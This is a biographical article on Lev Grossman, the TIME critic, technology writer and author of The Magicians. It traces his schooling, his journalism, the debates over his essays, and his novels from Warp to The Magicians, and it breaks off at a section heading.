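# Lev Grossman: TIME critic and technology writer, novelist of The Magicians, and author of the 2011 Singularity cover story

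## From Harvard and Yale to a job at TIME

Lev Grossman (born June 26, 1969) is an American novelist and journalist. Most readers know him for the *Magicians* trilogy, three fantasy novels that begin at a college of magic, but he was also on staff at the news magazine TIME from 2002 to 2016 as its book critic and lead technology writer. He appears in the history of public debate about AI because of one article, his February 2011 TIME cover story "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which brought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity to a mass readership. The Singularity is a predicted moment, which Kurzweil dates to 2045, when machines become more intelligent than people and transform human life beyond recognition.

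Grossman's education did little to prepare him for that subject. He studied the modern novel and wanted to write novels of his own. He came to technology through a series of jobs on the early web, which he took because he needed the money.

### Harvard

Grossman grew up in Lexington, Massachusetts. His parents, the poet Allen Grossman and the novelist Judith Grossman, were both English professors, and he told the science fiction magazine Locus (2011) that they were "professors all the time". He read constantly, but mostly science fiction and fantasy, which his family did not especially approve of. He told the online magazine Jewcy in 2010 that becoming a writer was such an obvious move in that family that it seemed "disappointingly un-rebellious".

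Grossman started at Harvard in chemistry and "didn't last very long". In a first-year seminar on modernist fiction, he read Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* (1925), about a single day in the life of a London hostess. Early twentieth-century modernists such as Woolf and James Joyce wrote in difficult forms with little conventional plot, but Grossman recalled in Harvard Magazine's *Novelist Lev Grossman on Why Fantasy Isn’t About Escapism* that he understood at once how the novel worked, in a way he would never understand electron orbitals. He switched to literature and graduated in 1991.

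He wrote fiction and criticism as a student. College magazines printed a few of his short stories, and one won second prize in a campus competition in his second year. He also wrote his first book review, which he thinks was of *The Best American Short Stories 1989*. In NBCC's *The Critical I* (2006), an interview with the National Book Critics Circle, he remembered filling the review with a "passionate, if not wholly relevant" elegy for Donald Barthelme, the experimental story writer. But fiction came first for him. He said he "couldn't and can't help doing" it, while he reviewed to support himself.

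### Six months in Maine

Straight after Harvard, Grossman tried to devote himself to fiction, as he recounted in "How Not to Write Your First Novel", an August 2014 essay for BuzzFeed. He was 22 and had spent the summer of 1991 in Boston working on a travel guide to Mexico, a country he had never visited. He spent the money on a used Subaru and set off for the American West, planning to stop in a small town, find undemanding work and write. Pennsylvania was wider than he had expected, so he gave up, turned north to see Niagara Falls, and drove back east to Ellsworth, Maine, where he rented one wing of a farmhouse on a dirt road miles from town.

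He wrote for five or six hours a day, and wrote badly, partly because he was applying the methods of Joyce, Kafka, Proust, Hemingway and Woolf, whom he had worshipped as a student, to a suburban childhood. He compared that kind of writing to a high-wire act in which anyone less than a virtuoso is a disaster, "and I was not a virtuoso". He was also trying to imitate Barthelme, which was worse, because "you have to be Donald Barthelme" to write that way.

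He had also misjudged his material. He thought he knew more about himself than about anything else, but later decided that he had known almost nothing about himself and could not have learned it alone. He knew almost nobody in Ellsworth. He failed to get work from temp agencies, a golf club, a newspaper and the postal service. Over the winter he applied to about half a dozen master's programmes in creative writing, and all of them rejected him. He left after six months, and nothing he wrote there was ever published.

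The essay is comic, written by a successful novelist looking back more than twenty years, and some of the detail (he describes breaking into his landlord's cellar at night to eat half-made pickles in the dark) has surely been polished. But his conclusion matches the rest of his career. At 22 he believed an ordinary office job was a betrayal of the creative life. By 2014 he had worked in offices for fifteen years, and his fifth novel came out on the day the essay appeared.

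### What Grossman took from Yale

He then went to graduate school at Yale to study comparative literature. Accounts of how he left differ. The author's note to the Maine essay calls him "a graduate of Harvard and Yale", and the readers' site BookBrowse says he holds degrees in comparative literature from both universities. But *5 Questions With Lev Grossman*, which North Carolina State University published in March 2014 before he spoke at a festival there, says he left Yale without finishing his dissertation. His publisher Open Road Media, in *Lev Grossman*, wrote only that he "studied literature at Harvard and Yale", which is consistent with all of these accounts.

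Grossman worked towards a PhD for three years and left before finishing his dissertation, according to Locus' *Lev Grossman* (2024), the biographical note to a later interview. He also said it was three years in *Lev Grossman Takes His Time*, Choire Sicha's July 2024 profile in New York magazine. He had realized that he "wasn't cut out for comparing literatures for a living", or for teaching.

He very probably earned a master's degree during his three years at Yale. The only source that lists it outright is an Encyclopedia.com reference entry, *Grossman, Lev (Thomas) 1969(?)-*, which dates from about 2004 and marks his year of birth as uncertain. That would be weak evidence by itself, but Sicha also wrote that Grossman went to Yale for a master's, and the *About Lev* page on Grossman's own website lists "degrees from Harvard and Yale", which implies at least one from each. American doctoral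 programmes often grant a master's to students who have completed the coursework, and three years would have been enough time for that. A master's without a doctorate is consistent with all these accounts, including the publishers' less precise ones. BookBrowse is wrong, however, that his Harvard degree was in comparative literature; it was in literature.

Grossman left graduate school in 1996, according to *Confessions of (Another) Book Reviewer* (2012), a column he wrote for TIME. He had spent three years there, which puts his start in about 1993. He joked that he had dropped out to spare the world another dissertation on Joyce and Woolf, and that nobody ever regrets such a decision. He did miss writing about books.

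Grossman still read science fiction at Yale. He told Jewcy that he once spent literally his last dollar there on a paperback of *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a boy whom the military trains to fight an alien race. He said it felt odd to be reading "rebel tracts" inside "the Death Star of high culture". At the time he had no idea why he was so attached to these books, but by 2010 he had a theory that linked them to modernist literature. He argued that modernism, fantasy and science fiction all arose at about the same moment, in response to the shock of seeing the car, electric light, mass media, mechanised war and big-city life arrive within one lifetime. In his view, fantasy was a way to mourn what people had lost in the change, while science fiction dealt more directly with the tools people had built, which were by then "rebuilding us". The theory is very broad, and Grossman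 expected that "ten million literary scholars" would disagree with him. But it shows that by the autumn of 2010, a few months before his article on Kurzweil appeared, he had come to think of technology as a subject for literature.

He also wrote fiction throughout his years at Yale. In 1994 he first attended the Community of Writers, a summer workshop in California, though he later told the website Advice to Writers that he had never taken a writing class.

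### Books, message boards and timedigital.com

Grossman moved to New York in 1996 and went to work for a web startup. He was 27 and at his desk there when he heard that St. Martin's Press had bought his first novel, *Warp*, for $6,000 after fifteen or twenty rejections. The startup was failing and had about six months left then. In *Revisiting My First Novel, Warp* (2016), an essay for TIME, he calculated that he had earned about $1,000 for each year he spent on the book, after his agent's fee. That implies about five years of work, much of it presumably done while he was at Yale.

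So he still needed a living, and he put one together from two kinds of work. The first was reviewing. In 1997 he bought a copy of Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine that prints very short reviews in very large numbers, rang its offices without an introduction and asked for the reviews editor. He dates his career as a reviewer from that call. (NC State's account has him establishing himself as a freelance journalist and only then turning to novels. That is the wrong way round, since he had sold *Warp* the year before.)

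The second was the web. Grossman answered a newspaper advertisement for an assistant at an unnamed literary magazine, which he learned at the interview was The New Yorker. He did not get that job, but he got one at a magazine company, reading its online message boards and deleting obscenity, libel, hate speech and copyright violations. According to New York magazine, this was how he started at TIME. He then managed programmers in the web division for four years before becoming a critic.

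Open Road Media's biography says Grossman was the producer of timedigital.com, TIME's personal technology website. Encyclopedia.com also lists him as a writer for Time Digital, which was a magazine as well as a site. AP's *Time Mag to Re-Launch Digital Title* (2001) described the magazine as a monthly spin-off of TIME that was about to become On, an "Internet and technology lifestyle title" with a user's guide to America Online, the internet provider then buying TIME's parent company. Producing the site and managing the programmers were almost certainly the same job, or overlapping parts of one. If the four years ran up to his appointment as a staff writer in 2002, he began in about 1998, near the height of the dot-com boom.

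In the Jewcy interview, he listed being a web producer, along with temping and graduate school, among the "un-fun things" on which he had wasted his twenties. But the job let him watch how people behave online for several years, and he freelanced throughout. Before TIME, according to the *Other Writing* page of his website, he "wrote about books and technology for a few other magazines". In 1999 he wrote for Lingua Franca, a magazine about academic life, about the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in Yale's Beinecke Library whose text nobody has deciphered. In 2000 he wrote for the online magazine Salon about Vladimir Nabokov's gay brother Sergei, who died in a Nazi concentration camp.

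Salon's *Terrors of the Amazon* (1999) best shows the two interests working together. After *Warp* came out in late 1997, Grossman began checking its page on Amazon, then a four-year-old bookseller that let any customer post a review. A friend gave the novel four stars out of five. Strangers then gave it one or two stars and used phrases like "infantile trash". Grossman responded by posting five-star reviews of his own book, posing as readers from Philadelphia, Atlanta and New York, and raised its average to two and a half stars. He had also tried to post a comment on one of John Updike's novels, posing as Updike and admitting to being an overhyped middlebrow writer, but it never appeared.

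Grossman supported his confession with reporting. He got figures from Amazon's head of public relations (6.2 million customers, who had written around two million reviews) and asked other novelists how they coped. The British essayist Alain de Botton had stopped reading his reader reviews. For an explanation, Grossman drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Grossman's summary of Habermas, most literate English speakers in the seventeenth century both read and wrote, and read each other. In the eighteenth, literacy spread so far that writing became a separate profession, and writers and readers drifted apart. Grossman added that the internet was reversing this by letting readers answer back, and admitted that, as a professional, he felt it as an invasion of his turf.

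The argument has held up well, though a few bad reviews of one obscure novel are not much evidence for a claim about four centuries of literary culture. Grossman took a new piece of consumer technology, tried it on himself, collected some numbers, and asked how it would change the way people saw themselves. A general news magazine could use a writer who did that. By 2002 he had been reviewing for five years and had run a technology website inside the company, so TIME already knew him when it hired him to cover the same two subjects.

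### The dates of the career

Grossman became a full-time writer at TIME in 2002. He published four novels while working there and left in August 2016 to write fiction full time. He has since also written a screenplay and occasional journalism.

- 1997: *Warp*
- 2002: joins the staff of TIME
- 2004: *Codex*
- 2009: *The Magicians*
- 2011: the Singularity cover story in February, *The Magician King* in August
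- 2014: *The Magician's Land*
- 2016: leaves TIME in August
- 2020: *The Silver Arrow*, for children
- 2022: *The Golden Swift*, its sequel
- 2024: *The Bright Sword*

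## Critic and technology reporter at TIME, 2002 to 2016

Grossman wrote around twenty cover stories at TIME, by his own count. As a critic, he kept returning to the question of whether a novel that is easy and exciting to read can also be great, and he thought it could. From 2004 he had a personal stake in the answer, because he was writing a fantasy novel.

### The hundred best novels

In October 2005 TIME's website published an unranked list of the 100 best novels, which Grossman had chosen with his fellow critic Richard Lacayo. They considered only novels written in English and published since 1923, the year TIME began. TIME's editor pointed out that these rules excluded Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, written in Spanish, and Joyce's *Ulysses*, published in 1922. Grossman later defended the language rule by saying that two people could not pretend to have read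 all of world literature, even in translation.

According to Lacayo, each man drew up his own list of nominees, and more than 80 titles appeared on both. They roughly divided the remaining places, so that each could include books the other might not have chosen, or even read. Lacayo's example was *Ubik*, by the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Grossman also championed *Watchmen*, a superhero comic, and was surprised to meet no resistance to the science fiction. Some writers missed out because the two critics preferred their short stories. One was Donald Barthelme, whom Grossman had tried hard to imitate in Maine.

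The overlap of 80 titles is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because both men had studied English literature and had probably read much the same books. They did not take the exercise too seriously, and Lacayo wrote that such lists exist to instruct and "of course" to enrage. TIME also had a commercial reason to print one, because its list of 100 films, published that May, had drawn millions of views.

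A few years later, when asked for his top five books, Grossman named *Mrs. Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Sun Also Rises*, *The Sound and the Fury* and *Brideshead Revisited*. Four of those date from the 1920s. He regretted none of his choices and would have added only one later book, Junot Díaz's *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. His attacks on the influence of modernism were therefore directed at the legacy of books he loved.

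### The American Tolkien

That autumn Grossman reviewed *A Feast for Crows*, the fourth volume of George R. R. Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire*. In *The American Tolkien* (2005) he conceded that Christopher Paolini, Robert Jordan and Ursula K. Le Guin were better known, but he called Martin "by far the best" American writer of epic fantasy. His main reason was that Martin's characters fight for money, power and love, and no side is simply right, whereas J. R. R. Tolkien wrote about a war of good against evil. "Martin may write fantasy," Grossman wrote, "but his politik is all real." The review is very short and asserts Martin's greatness more than it demonstrates it.

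He argued the case more fully six years later in *George R.R. Martin's Dance with Dragons* (2011), a review of the fifth volume. The phrase had stuck to Martin, he wrote, "as it was meant to", and he was happy to report that he had been "totally right". Tolkien had fought at the Somme and wrote part of *The Lord of the Rings* during the Second World War, when civilization seemed to be at stake. His world has two sides, while Martin's has seven kingdoms and gods who will back anyone who prays to them, which Grossman thought suited a more jaded age. Grossman also counted 11 major story lines in the book's 1,016 pages and rated Martin's skill at narrative above that of "almost any literary novelist writing today".

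The 2005 review has aged very well. Martin was already on the bestseller lists, but the HBO adaptation that made him famous came six years later.

### "Good Books Don't Have to Be Hard"

Grossman's praise of Martin as a plotter was part of a larger argument he had been making since at least 2004. Reviewing a detective story by the literary novelist Michael Chabon that year, he wrote that the membrane between literary fiction (novels that readers value mainly for style and character) and popular fiction was "rupturing". Lalami quoted the passage on her blog in *High and Low*. Grossman made the full argument five years later in "Good Books Don't Have to Be Hard", a Wall Street Journal essay that Boing Boing's *The pleasure of reading stories that don't bore* (2009) dates to August 29, 2009.

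One publisher of literary fiction reproduced most of the essay, with furious comments, in the University of Rochester's *Good Books, "Difficulty," and Plot*. Grossman began with the history of the modernists, whom he called "the single greatest crop of writers the novel has ever seen". He attributed their methods to the shock of modern life, as he would again in 2010. He wrote that the orderly Victorian novel felt to them like a lie, because events in life do not line up neatly or mean the same thing to everybody. In his account, the modernists broke up chronology and cause and effect, and so they broke up plot as well.

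Grossman next argued that while a reader of Dickens or Thackeray nearly always knows who is talking and about what, the modernists turned reading into work for a trained elite. In his view, they also taught everyone after them to associate an exciting plot with "supermarket fiction, and cheap thrills, and embarrassment". Serious novelists therefore left plot to genre fiction (fantasy, science fiction, detective stories and romance). Grossman wrote that difficulty had been exciting when T. S. Eliot practised it, but that in contemporary writers "it has just become a drag".

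He then noted that sales of adult trade books had fallen 2.3% in 2008, while those of hardcover young-adult books were up 30.7% so far in 2009. Nam Le's *The Boat*, one of the best-reviewed works of fiction of 2008, had sold 16,000 copies. Stephenie Meyer, who wrote the *Twilight* vampire romances, had sold eight million books in the first three months of 2009. Grossman did not think her readers were lazy. He wrote that adults were reading Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* because it "doesn't bore them".

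Grossman concluded that plot was coming back and that the novel was waking from a "100-year carbonite nap", a reference to *Star Wars*. He wrote that Michael Chabon, Donna Tartt, Kelly Link, Susanna Clarke and others were combining modernist language with genre stories, and that even Thomas Pynchon had written a detective novel.

Some of this evidence is weak. *The Boat* is a collection of short stories, and collections usually sell much worse than novels, so it is a poor example of how literary novels sell. Grossman's own list of the great books of the 1920s also includes *The Age of Innocence* and *A Farewell to Arms*, which have plenty of plot and are not hard to follow.

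Matthew Cheney made the historical objection in *It's a Plot!*, a post on his blog, The Mumpsimus. If the modernists had deprived readers of stories, he argued, the bestseller lists of the time should show it. He found Zane Grey, Edna Ferber, Pearl S. Buck and John Steinbeck on the lists of the 1920s and 1930s, but hardly any difficult books. He also accused Grossman of confusing how an author writes a book with why it sells. William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury* is as hard to read as it was in 1929, but it sells well today because teachers assign it and Faulkner won a Nobel Prize. When Grossman said that old hierarchies of taste were collapsing and genres were hybridizing, Cheney answered that this was "called The History of the Novel" and had been true for at least 300 years.

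Cheney was right that ordinary readers always had books with plots, but Grossman's complaint was mainly about prestige, which bestseller lists don't measure. If anything, the lists support his complaint, since Cheney noted that most of the names on them are now forgotten.

Other critics attacked different premises. Fox (2009), in *But Good Books Can Be Hard*, said that most writers he knew had never opposed plot, and that Roberto Bolaño's *2666* sold very well with little of it. The Rochester publisher pointed out that *The Sound and the Fury* does have a plot, which Faulkner told out of order. Seliger (2009), in *Good Books Don’t Have to Be Hard*, agreed with Grossman's essay more than with almost anything he had read, but a reader commented on his page that genre writers had been doing for decades what Grossman was now calling a revolution.

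Grossman replied to his critics as a group within a week. *Where's a Mohel When You Need One?* (Scrivener's Error, 2009), a hostile post, places the reply at Publishers Weekly and credits him with admitting "a couple of mistakes". He did not back down over *Twilight*. In lines quoted in *Lev Grossman vs the haters* (Seliger, 2009), he allowed that Meyer's millions of readers might be idiots, but thought it "kinda intellectually lazy" to say so. In his view, she was giving people something they really wanted, and critics did not yet have a good vocabulary for it. That is a reasonable answer to people who sneered at her readers, but it does not address Cheney's point about history.

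In May 2012, Grossman answered the critic Arthur Krystal in a TIME column, *Literary Revolution in the Supermarket Aisle*. Krystal had argued in The New Yorker that genre fiction is mostly escapism and generally inferior to literary fiction. Grossman asked what kind of escape readers find in Martin's Westeros or Collins's Panem, where the problems are worse than their own. He thought people read about such places to face their own troubles in disguised form and come to terms with them.

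Grossman also now offered a reason why critics lacked the vocabulary. They had learned close reading on dense modernist texts, which taught them to analyze sentences but gave them few tools for plot, which works over hundreds of pages. He argued that plot creates emotion, and that a skilled writer can make that emotion as subtle as anything style produces. He also considered literary fiction a genre, since it has its own conventions. In 2004 and 2009 he had described literary and genre fiction as merging, but in 2012 he denied this and objected only to ranking one above the other.

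Grossman ends the column with an idea from his technology beat. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, had observed that established companies watch for more advanced rivals but lose their markets to crude, cheap technologies that start at the bottom and improve. Grossman suspected that genre fiction would do the same to the literary novel, in "a revolution from below, coming up from the supermarket aisles".

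The analogy does not really fit his examples. Cormac McCarthy, Kazuo Ishiguro and Colson Whitehead were established literary novelists when they took up the apocalypse, clones and zombies. In Christensen's terms, they were the old companies and adopted the new technology without losing their place. *Social Dimensions of the Turn to Genre* (2018), an academic article on Díaz and Ishiguro, makes a related objection to Grossman's "revolution". It argues that writers who want literary prizes borrow the methods of genre fiction while keeping their distance from its low-status readers, so the borrowing does not show that the old hierarchy has broken down.

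The argument has lasted, however, as a description of what novelists were doing. According to *Literary Fiction and the Genres of Genre Fiction*, another academic article, the trend is now so familiar that even calling it a cliché has become a cliché. Grossman wrote on his website that people had rarely called him an idiot as often as they did over the 2009 essay, and added, "And yet I still believe I'm right!"

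### Jonathan Franzen, with otters

A year after the essay, Grossman wrote TIME's cover story on Jonathan Franzen for the issue of August 23, 2010. The cover carried the words "Great American Novelist". According to Kellogg (2010), in *Jonathan Franzen, on the cover of Time*, no living author had appeared there since Stephen King in 2000. In smaller type, quoted by Daily Maverick (2010), TIME added that Franzen's characters "don't solve mysteries, have magical powers or live in the future". Grossman's own novel about characters with magical powers, *The Magicians*, had come out a year earlier.

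Grossman has the sole byline on *Jonathan Franzen*, which opens with Franzen watching 41 sea otters float on their backs in a California estuary. "Otters are congenitally happy beasts," Grossman wrote, then introduced Franzen as a member of another threatened group. He argued that most novelists had begun to specialise, while Franzen still wrote big, all-embracing novels about how people live now.

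Much of his evidence was the story of how Franzen wrote *Freedom*, which was about to come out. After seven years of work Franzen had nothing but the voice of a discontented suburban mother. Then his friend and rival David Foster Wallace killed himself. Grieving and angry, Franzen bought chewing tobacco, which had been Wallace's habit and nearly made Franzen sick. He shut his office door and finished a draft in a little over a year.

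This is very good reporting on how a novelist works, but it cannot show that the novel is great. The Phoenix's *Critics' choice?* diagnosed TIME and Esquire with "Great American Novel Syndrome" and blamed the critical hype, not Franzen's books. Grossman's own wording was more careful than the cover's and much easier to defend. In the summary TIME (2013) reprinted, he called Franzen the most ambitious living American novelist "and also one of the best".

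### A critic with novels of his own to sell

*The Magicians* came out in the same month as the Wall Street Journal essay. Black Gate's *Conspiracy Theory* (2009) remarked that the essay was "perhaps not coincidentally" by a man with a grown-up version of *Harry Potter* on sale. Scrivener's Error used the essay to criticize the novel, complaining that its first two hundred or so pages have almost no plot. The newspaper did tell its readers that Grossman wrote the book.

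Grossman was already arguing for the theory in 2004, so he did not invent it to sell *The Magicians*, but he had started the novel by then. He told NC State that its first computer file dates from June 19, 2004, when he had just read Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell*, which "lit my hair on fire". His review of Chabon, which praises Clarke by name, came later that year. The theory and the novel developed together, and it is probably impossible to say which influenced the other more. Clarke's book did not go on sale until that September, so he presumably read an advance copy of the kind publishers send to reviewers, which would mean that his job led him to start his best-known novel.

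Grossman told NC State that reviewing affected his fiction "not as much as you'd think". He said it gave him a good view of what other writers were doing well, which he would then "steal" for his own books.

The more serious complaint, about disclosure, came from the blogger Edward Champion (2011). In *Dwight Macdonald*, he objected that Grossman had called Martin's series the great fantasy epic of the era without telling readers that Martin had supplied a glowing blurb for *The Magicians*. Champion was not neutral, having already published a very coarse parody of the 2009 essay, but he was right that the 2011 review should have mentioned the blurb. There is no reason to think Grossman was returning a favour, though, because he had been saying the same thing about Martin since 2005, four years before he published a fantasy novel.

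### "You" and Mark Zuckerberg

Grossman also wrote two of TIME's Person of the Year stories, about the person, group or idea that had most influenced the year's news. The magazine's choice for 2006 was "You", and the cover had a reflective panel in which readers could see themselves. Grossman offered the millions of unpaid people filling Wikipedia, YouTube and MySpace as a counterexample to the old theory that great men make history. His 1999 Amazon article had described readers starting to answer back, and he now saw the same thing happening on a far larger scale. He hoped it might help ordinary people understand one another better, but he also warned that crowds can be stupid and hateful and that the experiment could fail.

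Grossman now says he "notoriously" wrote the story. The choice did look like a gimmick, but amateurs have since made much of what people read and watch, as he expected. The hope of mutual understanding has been borne out much less. Grossman sounded gloomier in an interview for Five Books' *The Best Books on World Wide Web*. On one level, he thought, the internet was "a mass tool for pacification", because people who act out their lives in a fantasy are no threat to anyone in power. That is at best half true, because protesters have organised on social networks in many countries since the Arab uprisings of 2011.

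In 2010 TIME named Mark Zuckerberg Person of the Year. His website, Facebook, had connected more than half a billion people. Grossman reported from the company's offices and argued that *The Social Network*, that autumn's film about Facebook's founding, had got Zuckerberg wrong. He later revisited the choice in a column for TIME with the teaser "Did we get it right?" Facebook has since passed three billion users, so TIME was right if the test is influence, whether good or bad.

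### Reporting on gamers, pirates and drones

Much of Grossman's technology writing introduced small communities to outsiders. In November 2010, for example, he tracked down the programmers behind Napster, Gnutella, WinAmp and BitTorrent to find out what had become of them after their software upended the music and film businesses. Longform lists the story as "The Men Who Stole the World".

He often belonged to these worlds himself, but he wrote as a friendly outsider and asked obvious questions. In a 2015 interview with the cartoonist Kate Beaton, he said he had been a fan for years but admitted, "I've never really known what Hark! A Vagrant meant," referring to the title of her comic. She told him it meant nothing. The people he described sometimes objected. Gamers complained that his 2007 story on the video game *Halo 3* showed them in a poor light. Champion called an article that mentioned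 him "very fair and reasonable" but pointed out that he was using his real name and that newspapers did pay him for reviews.

His early 2013 story on drones, which the blog Afflictor quoted at length, contains one of the better predictions of his career. Grossman argued that drones would pass from armies to civilians, with results nobody could foresee, and would carry "pizzas across towns and drugs across borders". He had seen evidence of progress at the University of Pennsylvania, where small drones could plot a course through a hoop tossed in the air. To show how drones harmed people, he used a report by the Stanford and New York University law schools, based on 130 interviews with Pakistanis. One of them compared drones to a mosquito that you can hear but not see.

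He also cited an estimate that 76 countries besides the United States were building drones or shopping for them, and warned that America might come to regret the precedents it was setting. He got some details wrong, such as expecting Boeing to test a solar-powered aircraft in 2014, which it never flew. But cheap drones are now widespread, and Russia and Ukraine have used them against each other in enormous numbers.

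"Can Google Solve Death?", a September 2013 cover story that Grossman wrote with Harry McCracken, was about Calico, Google's new company for research into ageing. It appeared two and a half years after Grossman's own cover story on Kurzweil and immortality. Afflictor thought the headline overpromised and the article had little to offer on Calico, but liked it as a portrait of a very strange company. The article also described four projects at Google's secretive research arm: computerised spectacles, flying wind turbines, internet balloons and self-driving cars. Grossman and McCracken thought the cars were the most likely to change how people live. Google and its parent company have since given up on the other three, while the cars became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

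Grossman wrote two more cover stories of this kind, on quantum computing in 2014 and nuclear fusion in 2015. Neither technology had reached ordinary users when he left the magazine.

Grossman moves most quickly from jokes to large claims in *The Old Answer to Humanity's Newest Problem* (2015), an essay on charts. It begins with William Playfair, the eighteenth-century Scot who invented the bar chart, the line graph and the pie chart, and whose other professions included silversmithing, journalism "and extortion". Grossman then claims that humanity used to have too little information and now has too much, which it lies on "like the dragon Smaug on his gold". He argues that people's minds did not evolve to cope with so much, so they need art, especially pictures, to make sense of it.

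Most of the figures in the essay are other people's guesses. The research firm IDC, for example, expected the world's digital data to reach 44 zettabytes (44 trillion gigabytes) by 2020, but later put the total at about 64. Grossman's examples are more persuasive. In one, researchers analysed 120,000 Instagram photos from five cities and found that people smiled most in Bangkok. Another is a film about the Second World War in which the camera climbs a bar representing 8.7 million Russian military deaths, which at first looks impossibly tall. Grossman thought the dryness of the chart made the losses "more stark".

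## The novels, from Warp to The Bright Sword

Throughout his years at TIME, Grossman thought of himself as a novelist with a day job. He told New York magazine that he had always been writing novels: "It was just that people didn't want to buy them." To outsiders, he seemed to have turned to fiction in the middle of a career in journalism. He counts his first two books as flops. *The Magicians*, his third, came out when he was 40.

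### *Warp*

*Warp* (1997) is a realistic novel about Hollis, a recent graduate who drifts around Boston with his friends and has trouble telling *Star Trek* from his own life. Reviewers were lukewarm. In *An interview with Lev Grossman, author of The Magicians and Codex*, Grossman told Seliger that the book was "a complete failure" and that he had an agent for it only because a woman he knew at Yale had dropped out at about the same time.

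Amazon readers were much harsher on *Warp* than the critics were, and Grossman tried to drown them out by posing as three delighted strangers. As the reader from Atlanta he called it "the best debut I've read in ages", and as the reader from New York he more or less begged people to buy it. When he confessed in Salon in March 1999, the book was 136,495th in Amazon's sales ranking, just behind an out-of-print edition of an eighteenth-century novel. The last customer review, posted a year after publication, advised that *Warp* "remain unread".

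The only evidence for this is Grossman's own comic account, but there is no reason to doubt it. He was not unusual. In 2004 The New York Times reported that a fault on Amazon's Canadian site had exposed the names of anonymous reviewers, some of whom were authors praising their own work.

### *Codex* and the Voynich manuscript

Grossman spent a year and a half selling *Codex* (2004), and more than twenty publishers turned it down. In the thriller, a wealthy couple hire Edward, an investment banker, to track down a fourteenth-century travel narrative that may be lost or a fraud. Edward also becomes absorbed in a strange computer game and begins to notice things in it that match what he is learning about the book.

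Grossman told NC State in 2014 that civilization took four centuries to move from the scroll to the codex, or bound book, so digital formats would need a long time to settle down. He expected the paper book to end up "the emperor of it all" anyway, because novels evolved for it and it is still "the hardware they run best on". So far he has been right, since print still outsells e-books in the United States by a wide margin.

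*Codex* may also draw on a real book, the Voynich manuscript, which Grossman wrote about in "When Words Fail", an article for Lingua Franca in April 1999. Versopolis' *The Most Mysterious Book in the World* (2016) describes 235 pages of bathing nymphs, star charts and plants that do not exist, with some 38,000 words. The manuscript is named after Wilfrid Voynich, a dealer who found it at a Jesuit college near Rome in 1912. According to Luca Antara's *The Voynich Manuscript* (2005), a blog post prompted by Grossman's article, it was in Prague by the mid-seventeenth century and may be a hoax concocted to sell to the emperor Rudolf II. The blogger also warned that some of what Grossman wrote was inaccurate or out of date.

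The blog Cipher Mysteries, which recommends the article as an introduction to the manuscript, calls *Codex* "Voynich-ish". The link is the blogger's, not Grossman's, but the dates fit. If Grossman needed a year and a half to sell the novel, he had probably finished it by about 2002, and he may well have been writing it when he researched the article. The manuscript and the book in the novel are both old, of doubtful origin, and take over the lives of the people who study them. But Edward's problem is that he cannot find his book, while the Voynich manuscript is available to look at but nobody can read it. The article probably gave Grossman a mood and some knowledge of rare books, but not a plot.

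Grossman had an expert in the family for the computer game. His identical twin, Austin, designed video games before he too became a novelist. The brothers compared their methods in The Rumpus' *A Family Affair* (2014), where Austin called Lev "a more novelistic novelist than I am". Austin writes in the first person, which he traces to the dramatic monologues of Tennyson and Matthew Arnold.

*Codex* got decent reviews and did not lose much money. The blog Cipher Mysteries took it for a genuine international bestseller because the blogger's local libraries held 25 copies. In a 2014 essay quoted by New York magazine, Grossman wrote that his early fiction "had a chilly quality".

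### *The Magicians*

Grossman began *The Magicians* in June 2004, a week before he turned 35, after reading Susanna Clarke. He told New York magazine that his reaction to Clarke was "I've been doing it wrong". He told NC State that he had noticed a movement forming around Clarke, Neil Gaiman, Kelly Link and George R. R. Martin and wanted to join it. He has probably tidied up that memory a little, because the Link book he names did not come out until 2005. The story came from a dream about a beast that invades a classroom of magicians. He told Publishers Weekly in March 2026 that he had got only two good ideas for books from dreams, and that this was one of them.

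*The Magicians* (2009) is about Quentin Coldwater, a clever and unhappy teenager in Brooklyn who has never outgrown *Fillory and Further*, a series of children's books in which five English children, the Chatwins, keep finding their way into a magical land called Fillory. On the day of his Princeton interview, Quentin ends up instead at the entrance examination for Brakebills, a secret college of magic in upstate New York. He passes, works very hard, falls in love with a gifted student named Alice, and graduates. He moves to Manhattan, where he and his friends have magic and money but nothing to do, so they drink, and Quentin betrays Alice. Then a former classmate arrives with a button that can take them all to Fillory, which turns out to be real.

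Readers of C. S. Lewis will recognise Fillory as Narnia. The Chatwins stand in for Lewis's Pevensie children, and two ram gods stand in for Aslan the lion. Grossman had wanted to use Lewis's Wood between the Worlds, a quiet forest where pools lead to different universes, but his publisher's lawyers objected, so he invented the Neitherlands, an empty city that also links universes. The school comes from *Harry Potter*, and the characters know it because they have read the books. Grossman told Seliger that fantasy novels share more "DNA" with one another than novels in any other genre he knew. He said the metaphor came naturally to him because he has an identical twin.

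Grossman departs from most stories of this kind, in which reaching the other world saves the child or at least improves them. Quentin gets his wish twice, first the college and then Fillory, but each time he is soon miserable again because his unhappiness comes from within him. Fillory is violent, and one of its gods is dead and the other is a prisoner. The Beast that has seized power there is Martin Chatwin, the eldest of the children, who gave up his humanity so that he would never have to go home. Grossman described Martin to Seliger as "a frightening vision of the person Quentin could've become". Alice dies killing Martin. Quentin gives up magic and takes a well-paid office job, until his friends arrive at the end to offer him a throne.

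Grossman had made the same mistake. He told Seliger that at school he had been a "grade-grubbing, Gollum-like creature" who thought about nothing but college and believed he would have no problems once he got there. He found Harvard "much less magical" than he had expected. He was kinder about it in Harvard Magazine, where he said that Brakebills owes a good deal to the driven and peculiar people he met as a student. He told Locus that Eliot, one of Quentin's closest friends, is partly based on his college roommate.

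Grossman defended fantasy against the charge of escapism in TIME in 2012 and again to Harvard Magazine, both times using George R. R. Martin's Westeros as his example. The defence works for Westeros, but less well for Narnia, where plenty of children would happily live, and Grossman's own hero, Quentin, loves Fillory because it is an escape. *The Magicians* makes a better case than the interviews do, because Grossman takes the longing to escape seriously and then follows what it does to Quentin and Martin Chatwin.

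### Why magic is hard

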